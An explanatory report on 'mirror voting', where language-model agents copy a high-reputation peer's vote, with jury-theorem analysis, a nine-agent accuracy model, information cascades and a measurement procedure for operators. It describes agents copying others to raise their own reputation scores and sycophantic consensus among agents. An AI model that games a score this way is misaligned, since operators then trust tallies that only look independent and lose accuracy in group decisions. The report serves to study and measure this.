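# Mirror voting: agents that copy high-reputation peers in a group vote

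## What mirror voting is

Nine software agents vote on whether a code library still receives security fixes. One of them opens the maintainers' website, reads the notice and votes yes. The other eight see that vote beside the agent's name and its score for past accuracy, which is the highest in the group, and vote yes without checking any source. The record shows nine votes to none. Anyone who relies on it will probably assume that nine agents reached the same opinion independently, when eight of them copied the first. If the first agent misread the notice, all nine votes are wrong.

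In mirror voting, an agent copies the vote of a high-reputation peer instead of using its own judgement. The leader is the agent whose vote others copy, and a follower is any agent that may copy it. Groups of software agents, most of which now run on language models, often vote to settle questions, and people trust the result because they assume each vote is a separate judgement. Copying makes that assumption false, and the tally doesn't show which votes were copied.

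### The basic terms

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework funded by Australia's industry department, defines an agent as a language model inside software that lets it work in a loop, where it plans a step, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and repeats. This definition excludes a model that answers a single prompt. In this report, an agent is any program that casts a vote, because a model that answers once can copy a visible vote as easily as one that works in a loop.

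A vote is an agent's choice among the available options. The questions considered here have a right answer that does not depend on how anyone votes, such as whether the library gets fixes. When agents vote on a matter of taste, copying cannot spread errors, though it may cause other problems.

The aggregation rule is the procedure that turns the votes into one decision. The most common rule is simple majority. Under weighted majority, some votes count more than others. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a protocol of this kind for knowledge bases that agents maintain together. Each reviewer votes +1, 0 or −1 on an entry, and the system multiplies each vote by the reviewer's weight. The system adds the entry if enough reviewers took part and the weighted sum reaches a threshold.

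Reputation is a score that a system computes from an agent's past record. The system may show it to peers, use it to weight votes, or do both. Johnson's basic score is α/(α+β), where both numbers start at 1, α goes up with every good outcome and β with every bad one. Ignoring the gradual discounting of old evidence, a newcomer has a score of 0.5, and an agent with eight good outcomes and no bad ones has 0.9. Johnson counts a vote that matched the final decision as one kind of good outcome, so the score partly measures how often an agent agreed with the group rather than how often it was right.

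Two agents vote independently if, once the true answer is fixed, knowing one agent's vote doesn't help predict whether the other errs. The definition fixes the true answer because competent agents often agree without any contact. If the library does still receive fixes, for example, nine agents that each check the website will mostly vote yes. Agreement alone is therefore weak evidence of copying, and errors are more informative. If the followers err more often when the leader errs, comparing only cases with the same true answer, the votes are dependent.

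Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four notions of independent opinion and argue that the right one depends on circumstances such as what evidence the voters share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats independence given the truth as the most common version in the literature, but a rough one, because the truth is only one of many things that influence several voters at once.

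### Condorcet's jury theorem

The standard argument for trusting a majority goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters, so that there are no ties, choose between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and their errors are independent, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

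The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the result by comparing each vote to the toss of a coin biased towards the truth. The more tosses there are, the less likely it is that most of them land on the wrong side. Condorcet assumed that votes are independent. Later versions assume only that they are independent given which option is correct, and reach the same conclusions as long as each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, whichever option that is.

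Copying breaks the assumption that votes are independent. The assumption that each voter is competent still holds, and copying can even strengthen it, because a follower that copies a more accurate leader is right more often than it would be alone. Copying can therefore look sensible for an individual agent. But the group loses the benefit of combining separate judgments, since nine votes that repeat one agent's judgment carry no more information than a single vote.

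Philosophers disagree about how much harm an influential voice must do. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argued that the presence of opinion leaders does not by itself determine whether votes are independent, and that under certain conditions deferring to them can make a majority more reliable. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023), by contrast, shows that the theorem can fail precisely when the leader's opinions are reliable.

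A follower that copies the leader's vote also copies its mistakes, so any copying of a fallible leader makes their errors somewhat dependent. The dispute over mirror voting is therefore only about whether copying leaves the group worse off, which depends on how accurate the leader and followers are and how often the followers copy.

### Three causes of correlated votes

Copying passes information from one vote to another. The follower has to see the leader's vote, or guess it well, and have some reason to prefer it to its own answer.

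Agents can also vote the same way without seeing each other's votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to think that secret votes must be independent. Voters who never communicate may still have read the same misleading evidence, or reason in the same way because they learned from the same sources. A clone group, in which all agents run on the same underlying model, is an extreme case, and Johnson describes such agents' assessments as correlated draws from one distribution. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confabulation consensus" for cases where agents with the same biases converge on the same wrong rationale. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* similarly warns that AI reviewers may agree simply because they are all wrong in the same way.

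In the remaining case, one owner runs several identities and decides how each of them votes, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. This takes some effort when the voters are people, but Johnson notes that creating another agent identity takes almost none.

Some evidence of the practice comes from ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined agent registries that follow ERC-8004, a standard for listing AI agents on blockchains, and flagged feedback that appeared to come from Sybil identities. On Ethereum, 81% of the agents with a valid registration and a service on offer had received such feedback, the highest share of any category there. The figure covers ratings, not votes, so it doesn't show how often anyone stuffs a ballot. But ratings shape reputations, and an owner who can inflate an agent's reputation can lead honest agents to copy its votes.

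Mirror voting refers only to the copying. The other two causes matter to anyone who runs a vote because all three produce the same nine-to-none result, and the tally doesn't show which one is responsible. They also need different remedies. Hiding votes until everyone has voted blocks copying within that round but does nothing about a shared model or a shared owner. The causes can also occur together, for instance when a clone group copies a leader that runs on the same model as the rest.

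### An unsettled name

Research on software agents has no settled term for this behaviour, so readers have to search for the literature under several names. Economists use the term "herding", and "information cascade" when each agent in a sequence rationally ignores its own evidence and follows the earlier choices.

Work on language models mostly uses the term "conformity", which means changing an answer because of what peers said rather than the reasons they gave. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, agents exchange judgements with their neighbours over several rounds and adjust their own judgement and confidence each time. Conformity is broader than mirror voting because the neighbours don't need a high reputation.

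"Sycophancy" first meant a model's tendency to agree with its user, and some researchers have extended it to agreement among agents. *From Edit Wars to Agent Consensus* (2026), a review of what agent communities can learn from platforms such as Wikipedia, lists consensus collapse through sycophancy as one of the failures new to agents. The "sycophants" in Johnson's simulation, which agree with the highest-reputation voter, fit the definition of mirror voting exactly. Learn Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* describes a network where validators score the work of other machines, and one form of what it calls weight copying also fits the definition.

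*Reputation-Driven Voting Dynamics* (2019) describes a similar model from physics, the "reputational voter model", which ranks every voter by reputation. At each step, two voters who disagree meet at random. The lower-ranked voter adopts the other's opinion, and the higher-ranked voter's reputation rises. If the population starts evenly divided in both numbers and average rank, the time to consensus grows like exp(√N) for N voters, because the remaining minority tends to outrank the majority and keeps winning converts back. The model shows how copying spreads, but it can't show how much accuracy a group loses by copying because no opinion in it is correct or incorrect.

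Readers are likely to confuse mirror voting with a "mirroring attack" on a blockchain data feed, a term used in *An Incentive-Compatible Reward Sharing Mechanism for Mitigating Mirroring Attacks* (2025). A mirroring attack is a Sybil attack, in which one user controls several of the voters.

The other is "mirror voting" itself, which has an established and different meaning in corporate governance. Hu, Bishop and Partnoy (2026), in *Mirror Voting*, use it for index funds that vote their shares in the same proportions as the other shareholders. In an example from their summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Mirror Voting* (2026), if 60 percent of the active shareholders' votes favour a proposal, the fund casts 60 percent of its votes in favour. The phrase has the same meaning in contracts, as in the clauses collected in Law Insider's *Mirror Voting Sample Clauses*. The usage dates back to at least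 December 1998, when McElroy (1998), in *Voting of unallocated ESOP shares*, asked on a message board what authority allowed a trustee of an employee share plan to use "mirror-voting".

In corporate voting, a fund that mirrors tries to avoid influencing the result. When Hu and colleagues recounted 644,954 shareholder votes from 2005 through 2025 as if index funds had mirrored the other shareholders, only 12 outcomes changed. Mirroring among agents has nearly the opposite effect, because a follower that copies a leader puts its whole vote on the leader's side.

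### Where it arises

The most familiar setting is a panel of language models, where an operator asks several agents the same question and takes the most common answer. According to Yang and colleagues, most multi-agent frameworks still combine answers by majority vote. Agents that answer separately have nothing to copy, but many designs let them discuss first, so each agent may have seen the others' answers before it gives its final one.

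A second setting is the shared knowledge base, where agents submit entries and other agents vote on whether to accept them. The group persists from one vote to the next, so agents build reputations and there are leaders to follow. A mistake also lasts longer here than in a one-off panel. Johnson warns that once a false entry has passed review, other agents can cite it as a validated source.

Copying also threatens oracles, the networks that report outside facts to blockchains. A program on a blockchain cannot check who won an election, so it relies on people or machines to report the result. *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) describes a common design in which participants stake tokens on an answer, the answer with the most stake becomes the official one, and only those who backed it earn a reward. The designers hope that each participant will report the truth because each expects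 the others to do so. But the reward is for agreement, so a participant who can see or predict which answer is likely to win may be able to collect it without checking anything.

### The nine-agent panel

A small model makes the harm from copying easier to reason about. Nine agents vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each agent casts one vote of equal weight, and the majority wins. One agent, the leader, is right 80% of the time. The other eight are followers, and each is right 70% of the time when it uses its own judgement. Given the true answer, the nine judgements are independent.

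The copying rate, c, is the probability that a follower repeats the leader's vote instead of using its own judgement. Each follower decides independently whether to copy. At c = 0 the panel makes nine separate judgements, which is close to Condorcet's case except that the leader is better than the rest. At c = 1 all nine votes reflect the leader's judgement, as in the vote on the code library. At c = 0.5 each follower in effect tosses a fair coin to decide whether to copy. Except at c = 1, followers agree with the leader more often than they copy it, because a follower using its own judgement will often reach the same answer.

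The design is a variant of the opinion-leader model that Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced into the jury theorem in 1989, in which the leader is exactly as competent as everyone else. *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to agents who differ in ability and may choose among more than two options. In that version, the leader announces a choice but does not vote, and each agent follows the leader with a fixed probability and otherwise votes on its own private signal. In the nine-agent panel, the leader also votes, as a high-reputation agent normally would.

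The fixed copying rate is the least realistic assumption. Real followers probably copy more when a question is hard or when the leader's score is far above their own. If they copy more on hard questions, more of the copying would happen where the leader is most likely to be wrong. It is also optimistic to assume that followers' own judgements are independent, since eight agents from one clone group would share some of their errors even with no copying (c = 0).

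## How much accuracy copying costs

A spreadsheet is enough to calculate the nine-agent panel's accuracy exactly. The leader is right 80% of the time, and each follower is right 70% of the time when it votes on its own. The panel decides correctly when at least five votes are correct, and only the copying rate, c, varies.

### The panel under simple majority

When followers copy a leader, their votes depend on one another, so multiplying their individual chances of being right gives the wrong answer. This dependence comes entirely from the leader, so the followers' votes are independent if we treat the case where the leader is right separately from the case where it is wrong. Karge and colleagues base their general proof on the same two cases.

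If the leader is right, a follower is right when it copies, or when it doesn't copy and judges correctly. Its chance of being right is therefore c + 0.7(1 − c), or 0.7 + 0.3c. The leader supplies one correct vote, so the group needs four more from the eight followers. If the leader is wrong, every follower that copies is wrong too. A follower's chance of being right is then 0.7(1 − c), and the group needs five correct votes from the eight followers.

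If q is a follower's chance of being right in either case, the chance that exactly k of the eight are right is C(8,k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(8−k), where C(8,k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from eight. Adding up the terms for all sufficient values of k gives the group's accuracy in that case, and weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives the total:

group accuracy = 0.8 × P(at least 4 of 8 right, with q = 0.7 + 0.3c) + 0.2 × P(at least 5 of 8 right, with q = 0.7 − 0.7c)

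At c = 0.5, for example, a follower's chance of voting correctly, q, is 0.85 when the leader is right and 0.35 when the leader is wrong. The majority is correct with probability 0.997 in the first case and 0.106 in the second, which gives the group an overall accuracy of 0.819.

| Copying rate c | Group right when leader is right | Group right when leader is wrong | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
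| 0 | 94.2% | 80.6% | 91.5% |
| 0.1 | 96.2% | 66.3% | 90.2% |
| 0.25 | 98.3% | 41.9% | 87.0% |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 10.6% | 81.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.99% | 0.6% | 80.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

Without copying, the group's vote is 11.5 percentage points more accurate than its leader alone. This advantage shrinks by 4.5 points when the eight followers copy a quarter of the time, and by 9.6 points when they copy half the time. At c = 0.75, the group is 0.1 points more accurate than the leader.

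Each follower's overall chance of being right is 0.7 + 0.1c, which rises from 70% at c = 0 to 75% at c = 0.5 and 80% at c = 1. An operator who tracks only individual scores would see eight agents improve while the panel's decisions got worse.

### Why moderate copying does most of the damage

Copying loses much more accuracy when the leader is wrong than it gains when the leader is right. When the leader is right, independent followers already produce the correct decision 94.2% of the time, so copying can add at most 5.8 points in those cases, or 4.6 points overall. When the leader is wrong, independent followers outvote it 80.6% of the time. Full copying eliminates those correct decisions, which lowers overall accuracy by 16.1 points. The net loss is 11.5 points.

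Most of the accuracy loss comes at low copying rates because the majority can change once followers are more likely to be wrong than right. When the leader is wrong, a follower's chance of being right falls to one half at a copying rate of c = 2/7, or about 29%. Followers still tend to outvote a mistaken leader below that rate, but most of them can be expected to repeat the mistake above it.

Adding agents can raise or lower accuracy, depending on c. With 100 followers instead of eight, accuracy rises from 87% to about 93% at c = 0.25 but falls from 81.9% to 80.0% at c = 0.5. At c = 1, group size makes no difference. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* also describes this case, in which everyone votes on one shared signal and the group is right exactly as often as the signal.

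Copying at c = 0.5 also makes unanimous votes about five times as common and about a hundred times as likely to be wrong. In the independent panel, all nine agents agree on 4.6% of questions, and about one in 3,500 of those unanimous votes is wrong. At c = 0.5, they agree on 22% of questions, and about one in 35 is wrong.

### The correlation between two followers

Correlation puts the dependence between votes on a scale that works for any panel, whatever its cause. Score each vote 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. When the leader goes from wrong to right, a follower's chance of being right rises from 0.7 − 0.7c to 0.7 + 0.3c, which is an increase of exactly c. Two followers have nothing else in common, so their covariance is c × c times the variance of the leader's correctness. Dividing by the variance of a follower's own correctness gives the correlation:

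correlation = c² × L(1 − L) / [m(1 − m)]

Here L is the leader's accuracy and m is a follower's accuracy after copying, which is 0.7 + 0.1c in the panel. At c = 0.5, the numerator is 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04 and the denominator is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so the correlation is about 0.21.

Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, derives this formula for a leader of any accuracy. If the leader is exactly as accurate as the followers, the correlation is c². Karge also shows that the covariance depends only on c and L, so it is the same for every pair of followers even when their own abilities differ.

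The correlation between followers grows with the square of c, so it makes copying look smaller than it is. At c = 0.25 the correlation is only 0.05, which many people would dismiss as noise, yet the panel has already lost 4.5 points of accuracy. At the tipping point of c = 2/7, the correlation is still below 0.07.

### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes converts correlation into a count. The average of n independent votes varies less from question to question than a single vote does, by a factor of n. If the votes have an average pairwise correlation r, the factor shrinks to

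effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from survey sampling, where the statistician Leslie Kish used it for respondents who resemble one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to panels of language models and found that nine judges gave the equivalent of two independent votes.

Using a correlation of 0.21 for every pair in the nine-agent panel at c = 0.5 gives 3.3 effective votes. This is slightly too high, because each follower's correlation with the leader is 0.46. Averaging over all 36 pairs gives r = 0.27 and 2.9 effective votes. The same calculation gives 5.3 effective votes at c = 0.25 and 1.6 at c = 0.75.

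These figures are a useful warning, but they can't replace a direct measure of accuracy. The formula describes how much the average vote varies, while a majority decision depends only on whether the average is above or below one half. As more followers join the panel at c = 0.5, for example, the effective number rises from 2.9 towards a limit of 4.7, while group accuracy falls from 81.9% to 80%.

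Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, found a similar mismatch. Seven language models judged whether pieces of code were correct, and Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fraction of the code's tests. The effective number didn't measurably change, but panel accuracy rose by 1.8 points. Changing one vote can only overturn a 4–3 split, so all of the gain came from the 16% of decisions that were split that way, where accuracy rose by 11 points.

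The measure can also give a good procedure a bad score. In *Making Consensus Tractable*, Mossel and Tamuz (2018) study agents that vote on their private evidence, see all the votes, and then vote again, using Bayes' rule to weigh what they saw. They prove that each round makes an agent more likely to be right, and that by the second round the chance that any agent is wrong falls exponentially with group size.

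If the nine agents did this from independent first votes and knew one another's accuracy, all nine would adopt the first-round majority. The second vote would then have an effective number of 1 and an accuracy of 91.5%. Seeing other votes does no harm here because every agent has already recorded its own judgement, whereas in mirror voting the followers' judgements are never counted.

### What the jury theorems guarantee

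Several results since Condorcet measure how much voters can depend on one another while the majority stays accurate. In an early one, *Thirteen theorems in search of the truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) gives each voter a fixed probability of voting with an opinion leader. Copying reduces accuracy more in the 1989 model by Boland, Proschan and Tong, because its leader is no more accurate than the other voters. If the leader of the nine-agent panel were right only 70% of the time, group accuracy would fall from 90.1% with no copying to 73.0% at c = 0.5.

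Spiekermann and Goodin later let the leader's accuracy differ from the voters' and found the copying rate at which the theorem stops holding. For their more general model, Karge and colleagues prove that a large enough group is almost certain to be right if the copying rate stays below Δp/(Δp + 1), where Δp is the margin by which the average voter favours the correct option over any other. Followers who are right 70% of the time have a margin of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the limit is 0.4/1.4 = 2/7, as before.

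The leader's accuracy doesn't appear in that limit, so the theorem doesn't hold at a higher copying rate just because the leader is better. A better leader may also tempt followers to copy more. *Are good leaders truly good?* reaches its paradox by treating the leader as a source of information that voters take into account.

"Large enough" can mean very large. Karge and colleagues also give a formula for a number of voters that guarantees a chosen accuracy. For 90% accuracy with 70% followers and two options, it gives 29 voters without copying and 1,843 at c = 0.25. These are worst-case guarantees, and their simulations show that the simple formula can greatly overestimate how many voters are needed. The panel itself would need about two dozen agents to reach 90% at c = 0.25, which is still more than twice as many as it needs when nobody copies.

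Ladha took a different route in 1992 and asked only for the correlations between pairs of voters, whatever produced them. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state the theorem as a lower bound:

group accuracy ≥ d² / (σ² + d²)

Here d is the expected number of correct votes minus half the number of voters, and σ² is the variance of the number of correct votes, which is larger when votes are positively correlated. For the nine-agent panel, the bound is 66% at c = 0 and 51% at c = 0.5, while the true figures are 91.5% and 81.9%. The bound correctly falls as c rises, but it is too weak to use for a panel this small.

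At c = 0.25, the bound never exceeds 84% however many followers join, although the group's actual accuracy approaches 100%. Arrhenius and Markström explain that pairwise correlations leave out how three or more votes vary together. In their extreme example, a bare majority votes correctly every time, but its members change at random. The group never makes a mistake, yet the bound falls to zero as the group grows.

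Kaniovski (2008) makes the same gap precise for voters of equal ability. In one family of distributions, positive correlation lowers a jury's accuracy, and enlarging the jury can lower it further, up to a certain size. In another family, correlation has no effect. Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, extend the theorem to dependent voters in general, with Ladha's model as a special case. Someone who runs a vote can therefore infer little about accuracy from a correlation without a model of its cause.

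### Estlund's defence of deference

Estlund uses worked examples to show that voters can defer to the same leader and still be independent of each other. In one example, the leader is right 80% of the time, and two voters are each right 60% of the time and each agree with the leader 60% of the time. Both voters are right in 36% of cases, which is exactly 0.6 × 0.6, so they are independent. In a comparison case without deference, each voter is right only 55% of the time, so deference has made them more accurate without making them less independent.

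Estlund defends deference only when voters "add some wisdom" by choosing well when to disagree with the leader. Voters who always follow a fallible leader violate independence, and so do voters who agree with the leader on a random selection of questions, apart from special cases. When the leader and voters are all better than chance, Estlund requires each voter to be right at least as often as it agrees with the leader.

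That condition means that the voter must be right on at least half of the questions the leader gets wrong. When the leader is right, a vote is correct exactly when it agrees with the leader, so correctness and agreement can differ only on the leader's mistakes. In the nine-agent panel, the condition holds up to c = 2/7, the same tipping point as before. Estlund is right that some deference is compatible with the theorem's conclusion about large groups.

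For a group of nine, the condition offers little protection. At c = 0.25, a follower meets it by being right 72.5% of the time and agreeing with the leader 71.5% of the time. The panel's accuracy still drops from 91.5% to 87.0%, and the followers' votes are still correlated. Estlund allows for this, since meeting the condition shows only that the level of agreement doesn't by itself force a violation of independence.

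The way the examples achieve independence is also a problem. In the first, the two voters always vote alike when the leader is wrong and avoid making the same mistakes when the leader is right, and these effects cancel out, so the votes are independent overall. Estlund admits that this is hard to imagine in a real vote, and gives a second example in which the votes are supposed to be independent whether the leader is right or wrong, as well as overall. But they aren't independent when the leader is wrong. Each voter is then right half the time, so independent voters would both be right in 25% of those cases, but in the example both are right in 23.75%.

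Suppose the leader is right with probability L, and the other voters decide separately once its answer is fixed. If each voter is right with probability a when the leader is right and b when it is wrong, the covariance between two voters' correctness is L(1 − L)(a − b)². With a fallible leader, this is zero only if a = b. Agents that defer to such a leader and are more accurate when it is right will therefore always be positively correlated, whatever the exact figures.

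Selective copying could still make the panel more accurate, despite the correlation, if followers were good enough at spotting the leader's mistakes. If they copy the leader half the time when it is right, they would have to copy it less than about 15% of the time when it is wrong to match the accuracy of independent voting. A reputation score cannot help them spot those mistakes, because it is the same whether the leader is right or wrong on a given question.

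### How accurate the leader must be

Copying can still improve accuracy if the leader is good enough. Under full copying, the group is right exactly as often as the leader, L. Under independent voting, its accuracy is 0.942L + 0.806(1 − L), from the first row of the table. Full copying therefore beats independent voting only if the leader is right more than about 93% of the time, when the followers are right 70% of the time. In a panel of five, with one leader and four followers, the break-even point is 89%.

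In the nine-agent panel, light copying has a lower threshold and starts to help once the leader is right more than 84.5% of the time, because a leader that accurate should count for more than one vote and copying happens to add that weight. With a 90% accurate leader, the group's accuracy is 92.8% with independent voting and 93.2% with a copying rate of 0.1. Counting the leader's vote three times while everyone else judges independently works better than copying, with an accuracy of 94.5%.

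Copying lowers accuracy much more when the leader is overrated. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) notes that positive correlation can reverse the majority's advantage as well as erode it, and this happens in the panel. If the leader is actually right only 60% of the time, independent voting is still 88.8% accurate, but copying at c = 0.5 lowers the group's accuracy to 64.1%, below that of any one follower working alone.

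Such mistakes are easy to make with short records. Under Johnson's scoring rule, eight straight successes earn a reputation of 0.9. If a good outcome means a correct vote, an agent that is right 80% of the time has about a one-in-six chance of such a streak. Among eight agents that are each right 70% of the time, the chance that at least one gets eight in a row is 38%. The agent with the highest score may therefore have been lucky, and a long record is needed to establish that a leader's accuracy is above 93%.

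### Estimating the cost in a working system

Real followers differ in ability, share some of their errors, and copy at rates nobody has set. An operator can still measure how much accuracy the group loses to copying by running the same panel with and without visible votes.

1. Collect questions with known answers, of the kind the panel normally decides. Kohli's estimates of the effective number settled at about 200 questions, but a difference in accuracy needs more. If the two runs below disagree on 15% of 200 questions, the margin of error on the difference is still about five points either way.
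2. Have every agent answer every question without seeing any other vote, and record the majority decision.
3. Run the questions again in fresh sessions, with votes and reputations displayed as they are in normal use. Keep the leader's votes from the first run, so that only the followers' behaviour can change.
4. Subtract the group's accuracy in the visible run from its accuracy in the hidden run. The result is the cost of copying. To get a margin of error, draw the questions again at random with replacement a thousand times or more, keeping each question's two results together, and see how much the difference varies.
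5. Estimate the copying rate. In each run, take the followers' accuracy on questions the leader got right and subtract their accuracy on questions it got wrong. If this gap is h in the hidden run and v in the visible run, then c = (v − h)/(1 − h). With gaps of 0.1 and 0.4, for example, c is one third.
6. Find the leader's break-even accuracy. From the hidden run, let R be the group's accuracy when the leader is right and W its accuracy when the leader is wrong. Full copying pays only if the leader's accuracy exceeds W/(1 − R + W).

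The hidden run separates copying from the other causes of correlated votes. Agents that share a model make some of the same mistakes in both runs, so those mistakes largely cancel in step 4. These shared mistakes also explain why h is usually above zero.

An operator with old records but no hidden run can use a simulation instead. Kohli estimates each judge's error rates separately for easy, medium and hard questions, simulates independent votes at those rates, and compares the simulated majority's accuracy with the real one's. The gap measures the accuracy lost to all dependence between judges, including shared errors. It also overstates the loss from copying, because the followers' recorded accuracy already includes what they gained from the leader. For the nine-agent panel at c = 0.5, the simulation would use the followers' 75% accuracy and predict a group accuracy of 95.5%. The apparent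 loss would be 13.6 points, while the real loss is 9.6.

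## Checking whether the rules make copying pay

Economists showed in the early 1990s that a careful agent that only wants its own vote to be right will often ignore its own evidence and vote as others did. An agent that copies therefore need not be lazy, faulty or dishonest. Scoring rules can add further reasons to copy. An operator can work out whether a system gives agents these reasons before looking for copying in the votes.

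### Agents that vote in turn

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people who each choose between two restaurants. Everyone starts out believing restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private hint, and all hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the hints favour B, but the one person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers that the first had a hint for A, which cancels out the second person's own hint for B. That leaves the original 51%, so the second person also goes to A. The third person learns nothing from the second person's choice, because the second would have chosen A with either hint. All 100 people end up at A, although their hints together make it practically certain that B is better.

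If the second person had followed the hint for B, the third would have chosen B and so would everyone after. Banerjee calls the harm that the second person's choice does to later people a "herd externality". The second person doesn't bear this harm and so has no reason to avoid it.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently studied the same problem, using a model that is easy to apply to a panel that votes in turn. Suppose yes and no are equally likely at the start, and each agent's private evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time. Evidence for yes multiplies the odds on yes by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and evidence for no divides them by the same amount. Each agent sees the earlier votes but not the evidence behind them.

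1. The first agent has only its own evidence, so it votes accordingly. Say it votes yes. The others can infer what its evidence was, and the odds on yes become 7 to 3.
2. The second agent votes yes if its evidence also favours yes. If its evidence favours no, the odds are even and it tosses a coin.
3. The third agent sees two yes votes. The second vote counts for less than the first because it may have come from a coin toss. A second yes has a probability of 0.85 if yes is right and 0.65 if no is right, so the odds on yes are now 7/3 × 0.85/0.65, or about 3.05 to 1. If the third agent's own evidence favours no, the odds fall to 1.31 to 1. Yes still has a 57% chance of being right, so the agent votes yes.
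4. The fourth agent knows that the third would have voted yes whatever its evidence. The odds are still 3.05 to 1, so the fourth agent also votes yes, and so does every agent after it.

If the first two votes agree, the sequence is an information cascade from the third vote on. If they differ, they cancel out, and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

The first two votes agree on the right answer 59.5% of the time, agree on the wrong answer 19.5% of the time, and differ the remaining 21%. Because a split only restarts the process, 24.7% of sequences settle on the wrong answer (0.195/(0.595 + 0.195)). Adding agents doesn't help, since 99.8% of sequences are already in a cascade after eight votes.

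Nine agents of this kind would reach the right majority 90.1% of the time if they voted separately, but only 75.3% if they vote in turn. Individually, the later agents are still right more often than the 70% they would manage alone. The tally also looks convincing because all nine agree on 79% of questions, but about a quarter of those unanimous votes are wrong.

The result depends heavily on which evidence comes first. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of this research, gives the example of four agents, two with favourable evidence and two with unfavourable. Everyone adopts the proposal if the favourable pair goes first and rejects it if the unfavourable pair does. The survey also notes that watching others becomes almost useless when private evidence is very weak. With 55% accurate evidence, a cascade is right only 56.6% of the time, while the majority of nine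 separate votes would be right 62% of the time.

### What weakens a cascade

The coin toss in step 2 is a convention. If agents instead follow their own evidence whenever the odds are even, the share of wrong cascades falls from 24.7% to 15.5%, because two matching votes then always reflect two pieces of evidence. With this rule, a panel of nine that votes in turn would be right 84% of the time. An operator can write the rule into the agents' instructions, although the panel would still do worse than with separate votes.

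*How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) points out that agents that depart from the rational rule and vote on their own evidence also help those who vote after them. Banerjee proves that a large enough population can do better if the first several people choose without seeing anyone else's choice.

Cascades are also easy to break, because they rest on little evidence. In the example above, the odds never rise above 3.05 to 1, even after a thousand yes votes. A single published check that is 65% reliable and favours no would cut them to about 1.6 to 1, and the next agent would go back to using its own evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much occasional public checks would help if each check, like each agent's private evidence, were 75% accurate. Without checks, the thousandth agent is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one check per thousand agents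 raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

The model also limits how strong any one agent's evidence can be. *How fragile are information cascades?* notes that wrong cascades do not form if private evidence can be arbitrarily strong, because someone eventually has enough to outweigh the crowd's choices. In the code-library vote, an agent that opened the maintainers' website would have had nearly conclusive evidence. The risk of a wrong cascade is greatest when every agent has only weak evidence.

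### A leader that votes first

In the nine-agent panel, the leader is right 80% of the time and each follower 70%. Suppose the leader votes first and the followers know these figures. A yes from the leader puts the odds on yes at 4 to 1. A follower whose own evidence favours no multiplies those odds by 3/7, which leaves 12 to 7, or a 63% chance that yes is right, so it votes yes. The next follower learns nothing from that vote, so it does the same calculation, as do the rest. All eight copy the leader every time, and the group is right 80% of the time instead of the 91.5% it would reach if each agent voted on its own evidence.

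Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that when agents have simple yes-or-no evidence and the most accurate agent, which they call a "fashion leader", votes first, everyone else copies it, even if its advantage is tiny. A slightly more accurate leader can make the group much less accurate. If the first agent is right 71% of the time and the other eight are right 70% of the time, they all copy it and the group is right 71% of the time. If the first agent is right only 69% of the time, the second agent trusts its own evidence, later agents have more information, and the group is right about 80% of the time.

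They suggest that it may be better for the least accurate agents to vote first, but doubt that this order would arise by itself. An accurate agent that votes late is more willing to go against the others. With the coin-toss rule, a cascade has odds of 3.05 to 1 behind it, so an 80% accurate agent with contrary evidence would break it. If agents can choose when to vote and lose something by waiting, all of them would still like to learn from the others first, but the best-informed agent has the least to gain and will tend to vote first. An operator who sets the order can have the least accurate agents vote first instead.

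Copying is rational here only because the system rewards each agent for getting its own vote right. If it rewarded agents for a correct panel decision, a follower would do better to vote on its own evidence, as long as the other followers did the same. A follower's vote changes the result only when the other eight votes split four to four. If the leader voted yes, such a split means that three of the other seven followers favoured yes and four favoured no, so the odds on yes are 4 × 3/7, or 12 to 7. If the follower's own evidence points to no, the odds fall to 36 to 49, and no becomes the better vote.

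### Copying to look competent

In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) found that managers who worry about how the labour market rates their ability may copy other managers' investments and ignore what they know themselves. This can be rational for the manager, though it is inefficient for society.

A software agent has the same incentive if its designers built it to pursue a high score, or something that a high score brings, such as payment. Copying may spread even without this incentive. If an operator keeps the highest-scoring agents and replaces the others, and copying raises scores, the panel will gradually fill with agents that copy.

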